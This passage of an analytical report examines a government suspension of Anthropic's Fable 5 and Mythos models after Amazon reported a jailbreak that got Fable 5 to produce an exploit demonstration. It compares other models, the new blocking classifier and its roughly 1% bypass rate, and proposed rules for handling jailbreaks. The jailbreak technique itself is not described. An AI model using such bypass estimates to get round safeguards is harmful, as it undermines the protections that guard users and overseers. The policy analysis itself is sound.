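| Demonstrate how to exploit the one flaw | All eight it names: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 |

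The Chinese company Moonshot AI makes Kimi K2.7, so barring foreigners from Fable 5 would not have kept this ability from them. If the comparison is right, the finding would rate zero on the severity scale that Anthropic later drafted.

Anthropic is the only source for the comparison, and it didn't say in its announcement how many attempts each model had or how much help it got, either of which could change the result. Anthropic also changed its description of the report. On 12 June it mentioned only "previously known, minor vulnerabilities", but on 30 June it acknowledged that Fable 5 had also produced the exploit demonstration. A demonstration that Haiku 4.5 can reproduce is unlikely to be dangerous, but leaving it out of the first statement made the finding sound milder than it was.

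The best outside support for Anthropic's account comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. Anthropic showed her the report. In an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026), she says that Anthropic was not paying her and that the report showed "the model working as intended" for defence. She told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to the report. Her reading supports Anthropic's view that the work was defensive, but it does not confirm the results of the tests on eight other models.

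Other security specialists also defended Anthropic. Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a less powerful Claude model to create working ransomware in a demonstration. This supports the claim that withdrawing Fable 5 did little to deprive criminals of help, but it also raises concern about the models that stayed online.

### The government's case and Anthropic's objection

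Sacks argued that the jailbreak had to be serious because only Fable 5's guardrails kept the cyber abilities of Mythos from the public. He also accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety after it had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, who similarly thought that a company that kept describing its product as a weapon should expect a government to believe it.

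An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not exceed the level Mythos had set. This explains why the government took no action against GPT-5.5, even though that model could do the same tasks. The officials judged the jailbreak by what the underlying model might do if its safeguards failed completely, while Anthropic judged it by what Amazon had got the model to do.

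The government's approach makes sense as a first response, because when one technique gets past the safeguards, nobody yet knows whether a small change would unlock something worse, and an error in a model available to hundreds of millions of people could do serious harm. A short precautionary restriction is reasonable while testers investigate this by trying to extend the technique to more dangerous tasks. But a suspension of more than two weeks needs evidence that the jailbreak enables more than routine defensive work, and the government made no such evidence public when it issued the order.

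Anthropic objected that if a narrow jailbreak were enough for a recall, companies would have to stop releasing frontier models. This is probably right, since every safeguard in use has some weakness of this kind. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in this argument, but its point about other companies' models doesn't depend on its motives. It also said governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

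Officials also complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the executive order on advanced AI. But the order was voluntary, and agencies had not finished the framework it called for when Fable 5 launched. Officials could still fairly say that the company should have been more cautious while agencies were designing the framework.

### Suspicion of a political motive

Many observers saw the directive as punishment. In February, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company sought contract terms barring the Pentagon from using them for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label the government had never given an American company. Sacks had called the company "woke" and accused it of using fear to win favourable regulation.

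After the suspension, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, posted that each passing day proved his department right to have expelled Anthropic, as Fortune (2026) reported. His post shows hostility, but it is weak evidence of why the Commerce Department acted, because he didn't run that department and wrote the post two days after it sent the letter.

There is also good evidence that the suspension was not simply planned as revenge. The warning came from Amazon, which had invested $13 billion in Anthropic and planned to invest up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire. Intelligence officials had worried for weeks about foreign access to Mythos. The White House had led an effort to repair relations after the Pentagon dispute, and it lifted the controls once Anthropic produced a new safeguard. Sacks and a White House official both denied any connection with the earlier dispute, though they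 would probably have denied it whether or not there was one.

Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, wrote that he couldn't tell whether the government was targeting Anthropic or was simply extreme about national security. Distrust seems the best explanation. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the finding seriously and moved to fix it or pause access. Another source suggested to Axios that, without perfect safeguards, the solution might be a change of attitude that left everyone feeling "safe, secure and happy". A company's attitude is relevant to whether it will repair a fault, but not to how dangerous the fault is. If a better-liked company could have kept its model online with the same jailbreak, politics influenced the result even if nobody set out to punish Anthropic.

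Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the directive might make companies less willing to tell the government about their models. One person familiar with the matter called the result of the directive a de facto licensing regime.

### Two weeks of negotiation

Senior technical staff from Anthropic had arrived in Washington by Sunday 14 June and were due to meet Commerce Department officials on Monday. The talks ended on Tuesday without agreement. Press accounts said officials wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, which no company knows how to build. By Thursday, Politico was reporting a more achievable plan, under which the models would return and the two sides would develop a framework for judging future jailbreaks.

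Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. It blocks the technique in over 99% of cases and sends the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. At a 1% success rate, an attacker would have an even chance of getting through within about 69 attempts, but Anthropic says the resulting answer may lack the detail an attacker would need.

The figure applies to one technique, and Anthropic gave no comparable rate for variants. It also didn't say how many more harmless requests the classifier would flag, only that this would happen more often during routine coding and debugging. Programmers lost some legitimate help so that Anthropic could block a task that, by its own account, many other models would do anyway. The change makes sense as a concession to get Fable 5 back, but it is hard to justify as a way of reducing cyberattacks.

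CAISI, the government's testing centre, examined the safeguards from before and after the change. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued its directive because of a weakness in the safeguards. If Anthropic's summary is accurate, the department's own experts thought highly of the safeguards, but even strong ones can have a specific weakness.

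The government allowed Mythos 5 back first, for a set of US organisations. Mythos had the weaker safeguards, so this order would make little sense if Amazon's jailbreak had been the only concern. It makes more sense if the government wanted to restrict who could use the model, since it could approve a short list of known organisations. The Commerce Department then lifted the controls on both models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Fable 5 returned on Anthropic's own platforms on 1 July, while the company worked to restore it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's.

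### The terms of return

Anthropic published a list of commitments when the controls ended. It described them as a mix of existing work and new proposals, so they may not match whatever the government required in private.

- **Early access.** Government partners will receive models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, in time to test them before broad release. Anthropic's technical staff will work alongside the testers.
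- **Information sharing.** Anthropic will quickly notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, give them new safeguards to test, and show them its threat reports before publication. It will also take part in the vulnerability clearing house that the June executive order set up.
- **Research.** Anthropic will set up teams to work on shared government priorities and provide a "significant" amount of computing for government tests.
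- **Monitoring of reports.** A new team will watch the main channels for jailbreak reports 24 hours a day.
- **Common standards.** Anthropic will work with the government and other companies on a voluntary standard for security and evaluation, including a shared way to grade jailbreaks.

By early December, the public items on this list were furthest along. Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum had both published severity scales, the HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks was running, and Anthropic was working with the government to review applications for its most sensitive cyber access. Foreign partners had waited longer than American ones for access to Mythos.

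Outsiders can't easily verify the rest, because the commitments on early access and notification set no number of days and don't require either side to publish what happened. They also bind only Anthropic. The list doesn't commit the government to testing a jailbreak, comparing other models or explaining itself before it issues another directive.

### What a narrower response would have required

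In June, Anthropic and the government were much better at carrying out decisions than at making them, judged by the four stages that O'Brien and colleagues recommend.

| Stage | What worked | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Extensive testing before launch, and a fallback model already in place | An agreed trigger for withdrawal, and a way to check users' nationality |
| Monitoring and analysis | Outsiders found a weakness within two days | A common severity scale, and a neutral expert to compare other models before the order |
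| Execution | Anthropic shut down both models within hours and kept its others running | A restriction on the affected function, tried before a suspension |
| Recovery and follow-up | A new classifier, which government researchers tested before the return | Published conditions for restoring the models |

In a narrower response, Amazon would first have sent the full report to Anthropic and CAISI at the same time. CAISI had staff who could test the safeguards. Over a day or two, they could have run the same tasks on GPT-5.5 and a downloadable model, and tried to extend the jailbreak to more harmful work. If they had found what Anthropic later reported, Fable 5 could have stayed online while engineers improved the classifier.

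Officials who were unwilling to wait could have asked Anthropic to stop Fable 5 from doing security work in the meantime. The new classifier's false positives suggest that the behaviour in Amazon's report was hard to distinguish from ordinary programming, so a hasty restriction might have had to send a large share of coding requests to Opus 4.8. Programmers would have had a weaker model for several days, but people using Fable 5 to translate a letter or summarise a report would not have been affected.

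Anthropic would have had to accept this restriction before it agreed that the finding was serious. The government would have had to give Anthropic the evidence and more than 90 minutes. It would also have had to deal with foreign access to Mythos separately, by naming the organisations it objected to. Both would have needed a deadline for the test results. Without one, Anthropic could have kept arguing while the jailbreak still worked, or officials could have left the restriction in place indefinitely.
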